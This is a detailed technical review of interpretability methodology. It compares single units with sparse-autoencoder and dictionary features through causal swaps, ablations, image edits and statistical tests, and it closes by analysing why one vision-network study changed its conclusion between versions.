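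With DAS, the experimenter still must choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates set aside for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

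Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether either both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches. In the first layer, the best learned rotation gave a swap accuracy of 1.00, where 0.50 is chance, and a single direction for each pair gave 0.88. A search over groups of units reached only 0.60, and the unit-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73.

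The gap probably overstates the advantage of directions over units. The search tried only groups of neighbouring units, which explains how another set of units could beat it, and the best set might do better still. The DAS scores are also the best of three runs and come from the data used to learn the rotation. The method did not succeed with every hypothesis, which is a more convincing sign that it found something real. When the hypothesis was that the layer stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed close to 0.50 in every layer.

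A perfect score does not establish what a direction means, either. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, with an accuracy of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then split these directions almost perfectly into representations of the words themselves.

### The objection to unrestricted maps

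DAS uses a rotation, a linear map, but the theory behind it allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction on the map, the test can succeed for almost any hypothesis. If a network solves a task and meets fairly mild conditions, then for any algorithm that also solves the task, some invertible map gives perfect swap accuracy.

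Two of the conditions explain most of the result. Every input must produce a different activation vector, and for every possible answer there must be some activation vector that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, giving each activation vector a code with one part reserved for the value that the hypothesis requires. Swapping that part produces a new code, which may not belong to any real input, and the map can translate it into any activation vector that gives the predicted answer. The success then comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network normally computes its answers.

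Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They repeated the matching-pairs experiment with small invertible neural networks as the maps and reached a swap accuracy of over 80% on a network with random weights. On untrained Pythia language models, they reached nearly 100% for a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

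A map restricted to linear functions can no longer act as a lookup table, so the test can fail again. Sutter and colleagues suggest this restriction when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the feature linearly, though they say they cannot formally justify the choice. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Geiger and colleagues had already found that, in a random network, a learned rotation could raise swap accuracy above chance if the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

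A linear map therefore also needs a test on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map had low accuracy on the new names, which showed that the map was a form of memorisation. Running the same search on an untrained network of the same size gives a useful baseline, because any above-chance accuracy there comes from the search.

Swapping a single unit or dictionary feature mostly avoids the objection, because the experimenter does not fit the direction to the network's answers after a swap. The problem partly returns if the experimenter tries thousands of features and reports the one with the highest accuracy. That feature then needs a second test on images not used to select it.

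### A benchmark from language models

The most direct comparison of units and SAE features under swapping comes from language-model research. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, found that DAS was best at locating the intermediate values of a hypothesis, and that SAE features did no better than units. The comparison was even-handed, because the same procedure learned which units or SAE features to swap. It could select many at once, so the result applies to sets of units and gives little evidence about any single unit. The result is still disappointing for SAEs, because much of the test used the vectors passed between transformer layers, where Elhage and colleagues expect no tendency for features to line up with units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components substantially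 improved scores on the same benchmark. Sutter and colleagues' objection makes it hard to tell how much of that improvement reflects a better account of the models. None of these results shows how units and SAE features would compare in a vision network.

### Removing the pattern from the image

The experimenter can test the pattern's effect directly by blurring, covering or repainting the part of the photograph that shows it, then running the unaltered network on the edited photograph.

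In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose labels for a unit and an image generator draw each one, then measured how strongly the drawings activated the unit. To test a label, they told an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph and keep the rest of the scene. In a ResNet-50 trained on scene photographs, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching unit to nearly zero.

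The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed unrelated parts of the picture. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may have artificially lowered activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that someone still has to inspect the edits by hand. Using the same resolution for both images would remove one source of error, and having the model remove an unrelated object would show how much the editing itself changes activations.

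Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the unit's activation, so even a perfect edit of this kind tests only what the unit responds to. To test whether the network relies on volcanoes, they would have had to measure the drop in the class logit. That drop would still not show that the effect passes through the volcano unit.

### Edits and ablations in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares image edits with feature ablations in the same network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the last convolutional stage, which has a 7×7 grid of positions, then chose eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 image patches that activated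 it most.

The edits blurred the patch or the 3×3 block of patches around it. The ablations set the feature's coefficient to zero at the patch's position or at all 49 positions. Sharma measured each ablation's effect against the SAE's intact reconstruction, so reconstruction error does not inflate the drops.

| Intervention | Mean drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
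| Feature removed at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature removed at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature removed at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| 3×3 block blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3×3 block blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Removing a feature never changed the prediction in 400 trials, while blurring the 3×3 block changed it in 88. Blurring lowered the logit about 46 times as much as removing the feature everywhere did. Sharma attributes this to the network recognising aircraft from many features and regions together, so that no single feature determines the prediction.

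The effect at one position is tiny partly because the network averages all 49 positions before it classifies the image, so a change at one of them is divided by 49. Blurring a single patch is also a weak intervention, lowering the feature's activation by 0.310 on average, compared with 1.578 for the larger blur. This is probably because each position in a late layer depends on a much wider area of the image than its own patch.

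Both random controls have weaknesses. A randomly chosen SAE feature is usually inactive, so removing it changes nothing, and we would expect a drop of 0.000 even if every active feature mattered. The random blurs may fall on sky or runway at the edge of the picture, so they may underestimate the damage from blurring any part of the aircraft. Sharma also chose the eight features by hand, so they may not be typical of the other 8,184.

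### Why an edit and an ablation can disagree

Blurring an aircraft's windows in the image affects every feature that depends on those pixels, in every layer, whereas subtracting an SAE feature removes one contribution in one layer. If the windows activate ten features that each add 0.4 to the logit, removing one feature lowers the logit by 0.4, while removing the windows lowers it by 4. Both results are correct, because the first measures reliance on the feature and the second reliance on the windows.

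Ablating the feature can also have a larger effect than editing the image. A feature that responds to steam trains may respond to rails and smoke too. If an editing model removes the train but leaves the rails, the feature may stay active and the logit may hardly fall. Ablation removes the feature's response to all three.

An edit also puts something in place of what it removes. The network may respond to blurred metal as it does to cloud, and a generated background may contain evidence for another class. Choosing a replacement value for an ablation raises a similar problem, but here the replacement is a piece of an image and can affect every feature in the network.

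Sharma suggests ablating groups of related features, which would show whether several of them together account for the effect of the blur. An experimenter can also combine an edit with a swap by running the network on the edited image, copying in the feature's value from the original image, and measuring how much of the drop in the logit this reverses. If the edit lowers the logit from 12 to 7 and restoring the feature raises it to 7.5, restoring that feature alone reverses a tenth of the drop.

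Restoring a feature after editing the image can reveal reliance that ablation misses. In the earlier cat example, either fur or whiskers was enough for a logit of 6, so removing one feature had no effect. Editing both fur and whiskers out of the image would lower the logit to 0, and restoring either feature would bring it back to 6. However, the restored feature may not fit the edited scene, so the experimenter should also restore features unrelated to the edit and check that the logit does not rise in the same way.

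## Making the comparison between units and dictionary features fair

Any of these tests works on both a unit and a dictionary feature, but the two results may not be comparable. Suppose removing a unit lowers a logit by 0.2 and removing a dictionary feature lowers it by 0.6. The network may rely more on the feature, but the difference may also arise because the experimenter picked an unusually strong feature, removed more of the activation, or measured the feature on more favourable images.

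### Choosing the pair

A unit has no natural counterpart in a dictionary, so Colin and colleagues learned their ten CRAFT directions separately for each unit, from the whole layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly. They then considered three rules for choosing which of the ten to compare with the unit.

Picking directions at random biases the comparison against the dictionary. Colin and colleagues used ten directions, more than the number of patterns they expected one unit to respond to, so some of the directions probably capture leftover noise.

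Picking the most important of the ten directions biases the comparison in the dictionary's favour, because the units were not selected for importance. Even if the directions' importance scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution as the units' scores, the highest of the ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the dictionary would appear better. An experimenter who selects by importance should therefore compare the best of ten directions with the best of ten units.

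Colin and colleagues chose whichever of the ten directions was the most active on the largest number of the 300 images. They argue that this rule introduces the least bias because it does not use the network's output. It still gives the direction some advantage, since a direction chosen this way tends to have large coefficients, and both ablation and Gradient×Input give larger scores to larger coefficients. Measuring the unit on images that strongly activate it offsets some of this advantage. The rule also requires directions of equal length, because doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves every contribution unchanged but can change which direction counts as the most active.

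Any of these rules can choose a direction that has little to do with the unit. If a unit responds to beaks, its 300 images may also share a background of sky, and the sky direction could be the most active. The experimenter could instead choose the direction that contributes most to the unit's activation. Each direction contributes its coefficient times its weight on the unit, and this product does not depend on how the direction is scaled. If the unit's activation is 5.0 and three directions contribute 3.1, 1.2 and 0.7, the experimenter would choose the first. But this rule favours directions that closely resemble the unit, which makes a difference between the two harder to find. If the result changes with the pairing rule, the experimenter should report both versions.

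### How many units a direction combines

If a dictionary direction puts nearly all its weight on one unit, comparing it with that unit is almost comparing the unit with itself. Colin and colleagues measured how close each direction is to a single unit with the Hoyer sparsity index. For a direction d in a layer of p units, the axis alignment is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. With four units, √p is 2 and the denominator is 1.

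| Direction | ‖d‖₁ | ‖d‖₂ | Axis alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 0.74 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The index is easy to misread in a wide layer because it depends on the fraction of the layer's units that a direction uses. A direction with equal weights on m of the p units and zero on the rest scores about 1 − √(m/p). With equal weights on 50 units, a direction scores 0.72 in a layer of 512 units, almost the same as (3, 1, 0, 0) in a layer of four, and 0.86 in a layer of 2,048. Also reporting (‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂)², the equivalent number of equally weighted units, helps when comparing layers of different widths. This number is 50 in both of the wide layers and 1.6 for (3, 1, 0, 0).

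Axis alignment describes the direction's weights, not how its effect reaches the output. Melander and colleagues applied the same index to the activations of ResNet-50's channels and to the channels' estimated contributions to the top logit. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations, and the contributions became more concentrated with depth. A pattern may therefore be present in many channels while only a few account for most of its effect.

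### Matching the size of the removal

Removing a dictionary feature often changes the activations more than removing a unit does. For example, suppose that all 512 units of a layer have an activation of 1, and that ten dictionary directions at right angles to each other share the activation vector equally. The vector's squared length is 512, so each feature's contribution has a squared length of 51.2. Zeroing one unit changes the activation vector by a length of 1, while subtracting one feature changes it by √51.2, or about 7.2. Non-negative directions at right angles cannot share units, so removing one feature here amounts to removing about 51 units at once. We would therefore expect removing a feature to do more damage than removing a unit, even if the dictionary's features were nothing special.

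One remedy is to divide each effect by the length of the change. If every unit in the illustration adds 0.01 to the logit, zeroing one unit lowers it by 0.01 and removing a feature lowers it by 0.51. Divided by length, the drops are 0.01 and 0.07, so the feature still has about seven times the effect. This remaining difference is real because the feature's 51 units all push the logit in the same direction, which makes the logit more sensitive to a change along the feature than to an equally large change in one unit. If half of those units raised the logit and half lowered it, their effects would cancel.

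Dividing by length assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. If the logit falls only once the change passes some threshold, a small removal will score zero per unit of length and a large one will not. To avoid this, the experimenter can match the lengths before measuring anything, by subtracting only a fraction s of the feature's contribution:

x′ = x − s z_i d_i, with s = (length of the unit's change) / (length of the feature's change).

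In the illustration, s is 0.14, so 86% of the feature remains and the test is no longer a full ablation. Enlarging the unit's change instead would push its activation from 1 to about −6, a value that a ReLU never outputs. Comparing full ablations would require removing about 51 units together.

Another approach is to scale both interventions until they change the network's output by the same total amount, and then compare their effects on a particular part of the output. For a classifier, the experimenter could match the overall change in the class probabilities and measure how much of that change is in the probability of the class named in the hypothesis. Matching the interventions on the drop in that class's logit would make the drop useless for comparing them, because it would be equal by construction.

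The experimenter can also keep both full removals and compare each with changes of the same length in random directions. This is a low standard because, in a layer of 512 units, the cosine between a random direction and the output's gradient is typically only about 0.04, so changes along most directions that the network uses at all should affect the output more. The difference between the layer's activations on two ordinary images, scaled to the same length, is a harder control because ordinary inputs do produce changes in that direction.

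A full removal measures what the network loses without the feature, while a matched removal measures how sensitive the output is to the feature's direction. A comparison of units and features should normally report both.

### How the strength control can change the result

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested several of these remedies on language models. They compared two ways of computing feature coefficients, rather than units with features, and kept the model, the SAE and a group of 6 or 12 features fixed. One set of coefficients came from the SAE's encoder. The other came from a least-squares fit that used the features the encoder had found active, and it rebuilt the activations at least as well.

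For each set, they swapped the group's contribution between two sentences, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "is" to "are". They then rescaled the least-squares version to match the encoder version in some respect and recorded the remaining difference between their effects, in logits. To match outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's predictions before and after the swap.

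| What the rescaling matches | Mean gap, 304 inputs, "is" or "are" (Llama) | Mean gap, 24 inputs, "himself" or "herself" (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the change | 0.181 | 0.085 |
| Length at each word position | between the other two | 0.012 |
| Change in the whole output (KL) | 0.021 | 0.047 |

On the Llama inputs, matching the output left the smallest gap. The choice of what to match also affected individual answers. The encoder version made the model prefer the other sentence's verb on 175 inputs. With total length matched, the least-squares version failed to do so on 11 of those. With the output matched, the two versions agreed on all 304 inputs.

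The order reversed on the "himself" or "herself" inputs, where matching the length at each position left the smallest gap. The two versions pointed in nearly the same direction there, but their lengths differed by varying amounts from word to word, so a single scaling factor could not correct the difference. With only 24 inputs, Zhang and colleagues could not give a confidence interval for this comparison.

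Zhang and colleagues treat output matching as a diagnostic because it uses the model's outputs on the same input that it evaluates. The KL divergence includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", so matching it partly forces the two effects to agree. When the researchers left these two answer words out of the divergence, the gap on the Llama inputs was still small, at 0.029. On a set of 40 gender inputs, however, this version gave a larger gap than no rescaling.

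They also used other inputs to choose a single scaling factor for a harder set of coefficients, which were built to disagree with the encoder's. In the larger Gemma model, the mean gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs. On a similar set, choosing a factor for each input from its own output had reduced the gap from 0.752 to 0.028. Most of the close agreement therefore seems to depend on using each input's own output to choose its factor.

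Matching can also fail. For the harder coefficients on the gender task, 24 of 40 inputs had no permitted factor that matched the output. Inputs that were hard to match generally had larger gaps, so reporting only the matched cases may leave out the largest disagreements.

None of the controls is correct in every case, and agreement with the encoder does not prove that an intervention is right. For a vision transformer, the results suggest checking the length of the change at each patch as well as over the whole image, especially when comparing a unit that is active on every patch with a dictionary feature that is active on only a few.

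### Curves of removal and retention

A comparison of one unit with one feature says little about how many of each the network needs. A removal curve, such as C-Deletion, plots the damage against the number removed, and a retention curve, such as C-Insertion, plots performance against the number kept. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put both on one scale with the formula

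faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the output measure when only the set C is intact, m(M) is its value in the whole network, and m(∅) is its value with everything replaced. If the three values are 8, 10 and 2, the set retains (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%, of the performance. Applying the formula to everything outside C shows how much survives when C is removed.

The number of units or features removed is not a fair horizontal axis by itself, because one of ten NMF features is a tenth of the dictionary, while one of 512 units is 0.2% of the layer. An SAE has the opposite problem. Most of its thousands of features are inactive on any one image, and removing those features does nothing to the network's output on that image. Plotting the same damage against the total length of the change to the activations shows whether one curve falls faster only because each step removes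 more. The experimenter also has to state whether a channel counts once or once for every position in the image.

Melander and colleagues used both kinds of curve on image classifiers in their method CODEC. They trained one SAE on the channels' estimated contributions and another on their activations. Each SAE learned a set of modes, which are weighted groups of channels. For every ImageNet class, they took the mode whose strength best tracked the class, then either removed its highest-weighted channels from ResNet-50 or kept only those channels. They measured accuracy on the target class and on another class chosen at random.

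The second, off-target class makes this a stronger test, because removing enough channels will damage any class. Melander and colleagues scored each method by the area between the target and off-target curves, divided by the area under the off-target curve. For example, if the off-target class retains 95% of its accuracy on average over the removal curve and the target class retains 50%, the score is (0.95 − 0.50)/0.95, or 0.47. If both retain 50%, the score is zero.

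Contribution modes separated the two classes better than activation modes did, and using them to choose which channels to remove eliminated accuracy on the target class with fewer removals. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes for the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Removing channels became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. Contribution modes also did better than activation modes in a vision transformer, but removing channels worked less well overall there than in the convolutional network.

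Both methods remove whole channels, so the comparison avoids the problem of one removing a mixed direction and the other a unit. It tests how well each method chooses units, not whether the network relies more on directions than on units. The contribution modes have an advantage because their training data include the gradient of the top logit, which already indicates which channels affect the answer. Melander and colleagues also selected the modes using all 50,000 validation images, then tested them on images from the same set. This probably inflates both methods' scores, though it affects the difference between them less.

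### Do networks need fewer features than units?

The best-known comparisons of this kind come from language models, and they disagree. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They selected SAE features and neurons with the same gradient method and tested them on new sentences. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few SAE nodes eliminated the performance, but it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same.

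Some of the SAE nodes were error nodes, as in Kim and colleagues' vision circuits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be fairly compared with neurons. When they removed the error nodes for the vectors passed between layers, the retained features performed much worse. Error nodes can even make a poor dictionary score better because, as *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out, they let through information that the SAE did not encode. The removal result is less open to this objection, since it held even when Marks and colleagues left every error node in place.

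*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons took their neurons from the wrong part of the MLP. An MLP computes a long list of hidden activations, passing each through an activation function, and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier work had treated the entries of the output vector as neurons. Using the hidden activations instead reduced the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100 on the same verb task in Llama 3.1 8B.

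SAE features still needed somewhat fewer nodes than neurons until Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked the neurons. They replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for the current input before computing a gradient. About 200 neurons then scored nearly perfectly on both retention and removal, about as well as the SAE features, even though the SAE results had some advantage because they could also include error nodes.

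The better ranking method probably does not explain the whole disagreement. *RelP* (2025) applied the same method to Pythia-70M with Marks and colleagues' SAEs and again found that removing a few SAE nodes did as much damage as removing hundreds of neurons. The location of the neurons seems to matter more, although the two studies also used different models and SAEs. Marks and colleagues' result is good evidence against using the entries of a transformer's output vectors as a basis, but weak evidence against using the hidden neurons inside its MLPs.

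A small set of neurons can also be less informative than it seems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied six tasks in five language models and selected hidden MLP neurons separately for each of 1,000 examples of a task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the set selected for any one example. Two ranking methods also found sets that overlapped little for the same task. The verb task's neurons may be unusually consistent because its sentences are built from a few templates. The study found preliminary evidence that dictionary features were no more consistent than neurons.

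Vision transformers have MLPs of the same kind, so a study that compares SAE features only with the entries of the token vectors may underestimate units. It should also test the hidden MLP neurons. Convolutional channels that pass through a ReLU are already in the more favourable position.

### Images, controls and statistical tests

Testing on new images matters more for dictionary features than for units. The ten directions of a dictionary learned from 300 images partly reflect noise in those images, whereas the unit existed before anyone chose the images. If the experimenter scores both on the same 300 images, the feature may look better than it would on others. Learning the dictionary on some images and testing both the feature and the unit on the rest removes this advantage.

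The experimenter also has to decide whether to test units and dictionary features on the same images. Suppose removing feature A lowers the logit by 2 in the 1% of images where it appears, and removing feature B lowers it by 0.5 in the 10% of images where it appears. Measured only on the images where each appears, A has four times the effect of B. Averaged over all images, B has the larger effect, with a drop of 0.05 compared to 0.02 for A.

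Even when units and dictionary features each have their own images, the way the images are chosen can favour one over the other. For their experiments with human observers, Colin and colleagues collected 2,900 images for each unit, the 2,500 that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least. They then ranked those images to find the ones that best showed the dictionary feature. Other ImageNet images might have activated the feature more strongly, so this procedure could put the dictionary at a disadvantage.

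Once each unit is paired with a feature, the analysis should use the difference within each pair, because effects vary greatly between layers. Colin and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the mean difference was zero. Suppose that in 80 pairs, removing the feature lowers the logit by an average of 0.05 more than removing the unit, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√80, or 0.022, so t is about 2.2 and p is about 0.03. The effect size, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is only 0.25, so in many pairs removing the unit would lower the logit more. The 95% interval, about 0.005 to 0.095 logits, is more informative than the p-value. An interval that included zero would show that the two sides were equivalent only if it also excluded every difference large enough to matter.

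Changed predictions need a different test, McNemar's, which uses only the images that one version of the network gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, 15 images might be wrong only after removing the feature and 5 only after removing the unit. If both outcomes were equally likely, the probability that 15 or more of these 20 images would be wrong only after removing the feature is about 0.02.

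Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, combined this test with matched random controls in a language model. They removed small sets of SAE features that were active across many examples of a task, then compared the results with removing 20 random sets of the same size, whose features had similar activation frequency and strength. This matching corrects the weakness in Sharma's aircraft study, where randomly chosen features were usually inactive. When the feature directions have length one, matching activation strength also roughly matches the size of the change.

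In one task, removing nine targeted features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets reduced it to 93.6% on average. Removing the targeted features lowered accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, but sometimes only slightly. In a copying task with another SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the targeted features and 98.3% after removing random ones.

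The McNemar test was significant in both cases, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But Hoang and colleagues used only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so a removal could only lower accuracy, and with enough examples almost any damage would be significant. The comparison with the random sets is more useful, but the number of sets limits it. If a targeted removal does more damage than removing any of the 20 random sets, a test based on rank alone gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05. Reaching 0.01 would take at least 99 random sets.

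Removing a feature can do more damage than removing random features even if the feature is not specific to one class. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also selected whole attention heads and MLPs for each task, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same types. But with one of its two ranking methods, removing components selected for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Sets of individual neurons were much more clearly task-specific. In a vision network, the equivalent control for features selected for "ski resort" would be to remove features selected for "kitchen" and measure how much accuracy on ski resorts falls.

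## The ResNet50 and VGG16 study, whose answer changed between versions

Colin and colleagues compared single units with matched dictionary features in vision networks. In the first version of their paper (November 2024), they concluded that ResNet50 relies significantly more on dictionary features than on units. In the second version (March 2026), they found no significant difference in ResNet50 and a small one in VGG16. They also changed how they measured importance, so the two results do not simply contradict each other.

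### The design

Both networks classify ImageNet images, ResNet50 with 76% accuracy and VGG16 with 72%. Colin and colleagues took 80 units from each. The ResNet50 units are spread over 43 layers and come from a list that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2023. The VGG16 units are a random sample from 11 layers. A ReLU follows each chosen layer, as NMF requires.

Colin and colleagues compared each unit with one feature. To choose the feature, they used CRAFT to learn ten directions from the 300 images that most activate the unit, then took the direction that was active most often. They scored the importance of each unit and each feature across the 300 images that activate it most, then subtracted the unit's score from the feature's. A positive difference means that the network relies more on the feature.

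### The two results

Version 1 covered only ResNet50. Colin and colleagues set each unit or feature to zero and measured the drop in the logit. They concluded that the network relies significantly more on "distributed" features, their term at the time for dictionary features, than on single units. The gap grew with depth, except in one group of layers.

Version 2 replaced the ablation with Gradient×Input and added VGG16. The table gives the results from version 2. The feature's advantage is in the same units as the importance score, and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

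| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the test | 78 | 77 |
| Mean difference, feature minus unit | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| t | 0.93 | 3.34 |
| p | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| Standardised effect | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −0.0002 to 0.0006 | about 0.001 to 0.003 |

The paper reports 77 degrees of freedom for ResNet50 and 76 for VGG16. The number of pairs is one more than the degrees of freedom, so the tests included 78 and 77 pairs. Two ResNet50 pairs and three VGG16 pairs are therefore missing, and the paper does not explain why.

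The standardised effect size is t divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which gives 0.93/√78 = 0.11 for ResNet50 and 3.34/√77 = 0.38 for VGG16. (Dividing the rounded mean by the rounded standard deviation gives 0.40 for VGG16.) If the differences follow a normal distribution, the feature scores higher than its unit in about 54% of ResNet50 pairs and 65% of VGG16 pairs.

The standard error for the ResNet50 interval is 0.0018/√78, or 0.0002. Multiplying this by 1.99, the critical value of t for 77 degrees of freedom, gives a margin of 0.0004 on either side of the mean.

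The evidence that VGG16 favours dictionary features more than ResNet50 does is weak. The mean difference in importance scores is ten times as large in VGG16, but the two networks' scores may not be on the same scale. The standardised effects avoid that problem, and their 95% intervals overlap, at roughly −0.12 to 0.33 for ResNet50 and 0.15 to 0.61 for VGG16. A rough test of the difference between the two effects gives a p-value of about 0.09.

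### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A p-value of 0.36 means that if the true mean difference were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur 36% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with zero and with every other value in the interval. At the upper end, 0.0006, the feature's advantage would be a third of a standard deviation, nearly as large as the estimate for VGG16.

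The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. If the true advantage in ResNet50 were 0.2 standard deviations, a test with 78 pairs would detect it only about 40% of the time. The advantage would have to be about 0.32 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

To show that two quantities are equal for practical purposes, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above the negative margin, and the other tests whether it is below the positive margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that the difference lies between the two margins. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely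 between them.

For ResNet50, the 90% interval runs from about −0.00014 to 0.00054, so the data would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.0006 and fail one with a margin of 0.0005. Choosing between these margins requires knowing how important a typical unit is, but version 2 reports only the differences. A difference of 0.0005 would be 5% of the average unit's importance if that average were 0.01, which most people would call negligible, but half of it if the average were 0.001.

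Colin and colleagues conclude that models rely "no less" on dictionary elements than on neuron axes. This claim is one-sided, so it needs only a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the features could be worse than the units by more than the margin. The VGG16 result supports the claim directly, since its whole interval is above zero. In ResNet50, the data rule out a disadvantage for the features larger than about 0.00014 at the one-sided 5% level. "No less" is therefore easier to defend than "equal", though it still depends on 0.00014 being a small amount of importance.

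The test does not establish their further claim that the matched elements have comparable importance, which would make the human comparison fair. The mean difference can be near zero even if half of the features are much more important than their matched units and the other half much less important. In ResNet50, the standard deviation of the differences is nine times the mean, so the elements are at best matched on average, not pair by pair. In VGG16, the test showed a difference even in the average.

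### What changed between the versions

At least three things changed at once: the importance measure, the statistical test and the sample. Any of them could have affected the result.

The new measure matters only where the logit is nonlinear in the unit or feature, because Gradient×Input equals the drop from zeroing where the logit is linear. Both measures give more credit to larger contributions, so dictionary features can still have an advantage from their size after the switch, but size affects the score differently. Suppose a feature adds 4 to a sum, a unit adds 1, and the sum is 5. The table shows the importance of each for two possible outputs.

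| Output | Measure | Feature | Unit | Feature's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, capped at 3 | Zeroing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum, capped at 3 | Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount of the sum above 3 | Zeroing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount of the sum above 3 | Gradient×Input | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With the cap, only the feature is large enough for its removal to bring the sum below 3, and the gradient does not capture this effect. If ResNet50 often behaves this way, version 1 found a real difference that version 2's measure could not detect. With the threshold, Gradient×Input exaggerates the feature's advantage, so the change of measure could also have exaggerated a difference rather than hidden one.

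In version 1 the gap grew with depth, which is a reason to doubt that the measure explains everything. The computation after a layer usually becomes closer to linear towards the end of a network, so ablation and Gradient×Input should agree best in the deepest layers, where version 1 found the largest gap. If that gap was real, Gradient×Input should have detected much of it.

Pooling the layers may have hidden a difference confined to the deepest ones. Version 2 reports one test for all 78 ResNet50 pairs and no separate results by depth. If the mean difference were 0.0008 in the 20 deepest pairs and zero in the other 58, the overall mean would round to the published 0.0002. Pooling also gives layers with large scores the most influence. The published formula for Gradient×Input does not specify how to combine the scores at different image positions. Adding them estimates the effect of removing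 the whole channel. Averaging them divides that estimate by 3,136 in a layer with a 56×56 grid but by only 49 in a layer with a 7×7 grid, so the deep layers would dominate the mean.

Reconstruction error may also have inflated the features' scores in version 1, but not the units' scores, because zeroing a unit requires no reconstruction. The features' scores would be inflated if Colin and colleagues passed reconstructed activations to the later layers and measured the drop from the original network's logit.

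The choice of statistical test can change a conclusion even when the scores stay the same. Version 2 uses one difference per pair and tests whether their mean is zero. A few extreme pairs can increase the standard deviation enough to hide a small but consistent advantage, which a rank-based test might detect. Eighty pairs with 300 images each provide 24,000 image-level differences, but the images for one pair all concern the same unit and feature, so treating them as independent would make a small difference look far more certain than it is. Version 2 avoids this mistake, but its intervals may still be somewhat too narrow because several pairs often come from the same layer, especially in VGG16.

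Changes in the sample are a less likely explanation for ResNet50. Adding VGG16 cannot affect a separate test on ResNet50, and the two missing pairs are probably too few to matter. Even if both had favoured the feature by 0.009, five times the standard deviation, adding them back would raise t only to about 1.7, which is still not significant. This assumes the other 78 pairs are the same in both versions, but new dictionaries could have changed which direction was paired with each unit across the whole sample.

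Version 2 does not report ablation results for its own pairs, so the paper does not isolate the cause of the changed answer. Until someone isolates it, version 2 does not refute the ablation result, even though it has replaced version 1 as the source for the study's current conclusion.

### A similar result in AlexNet

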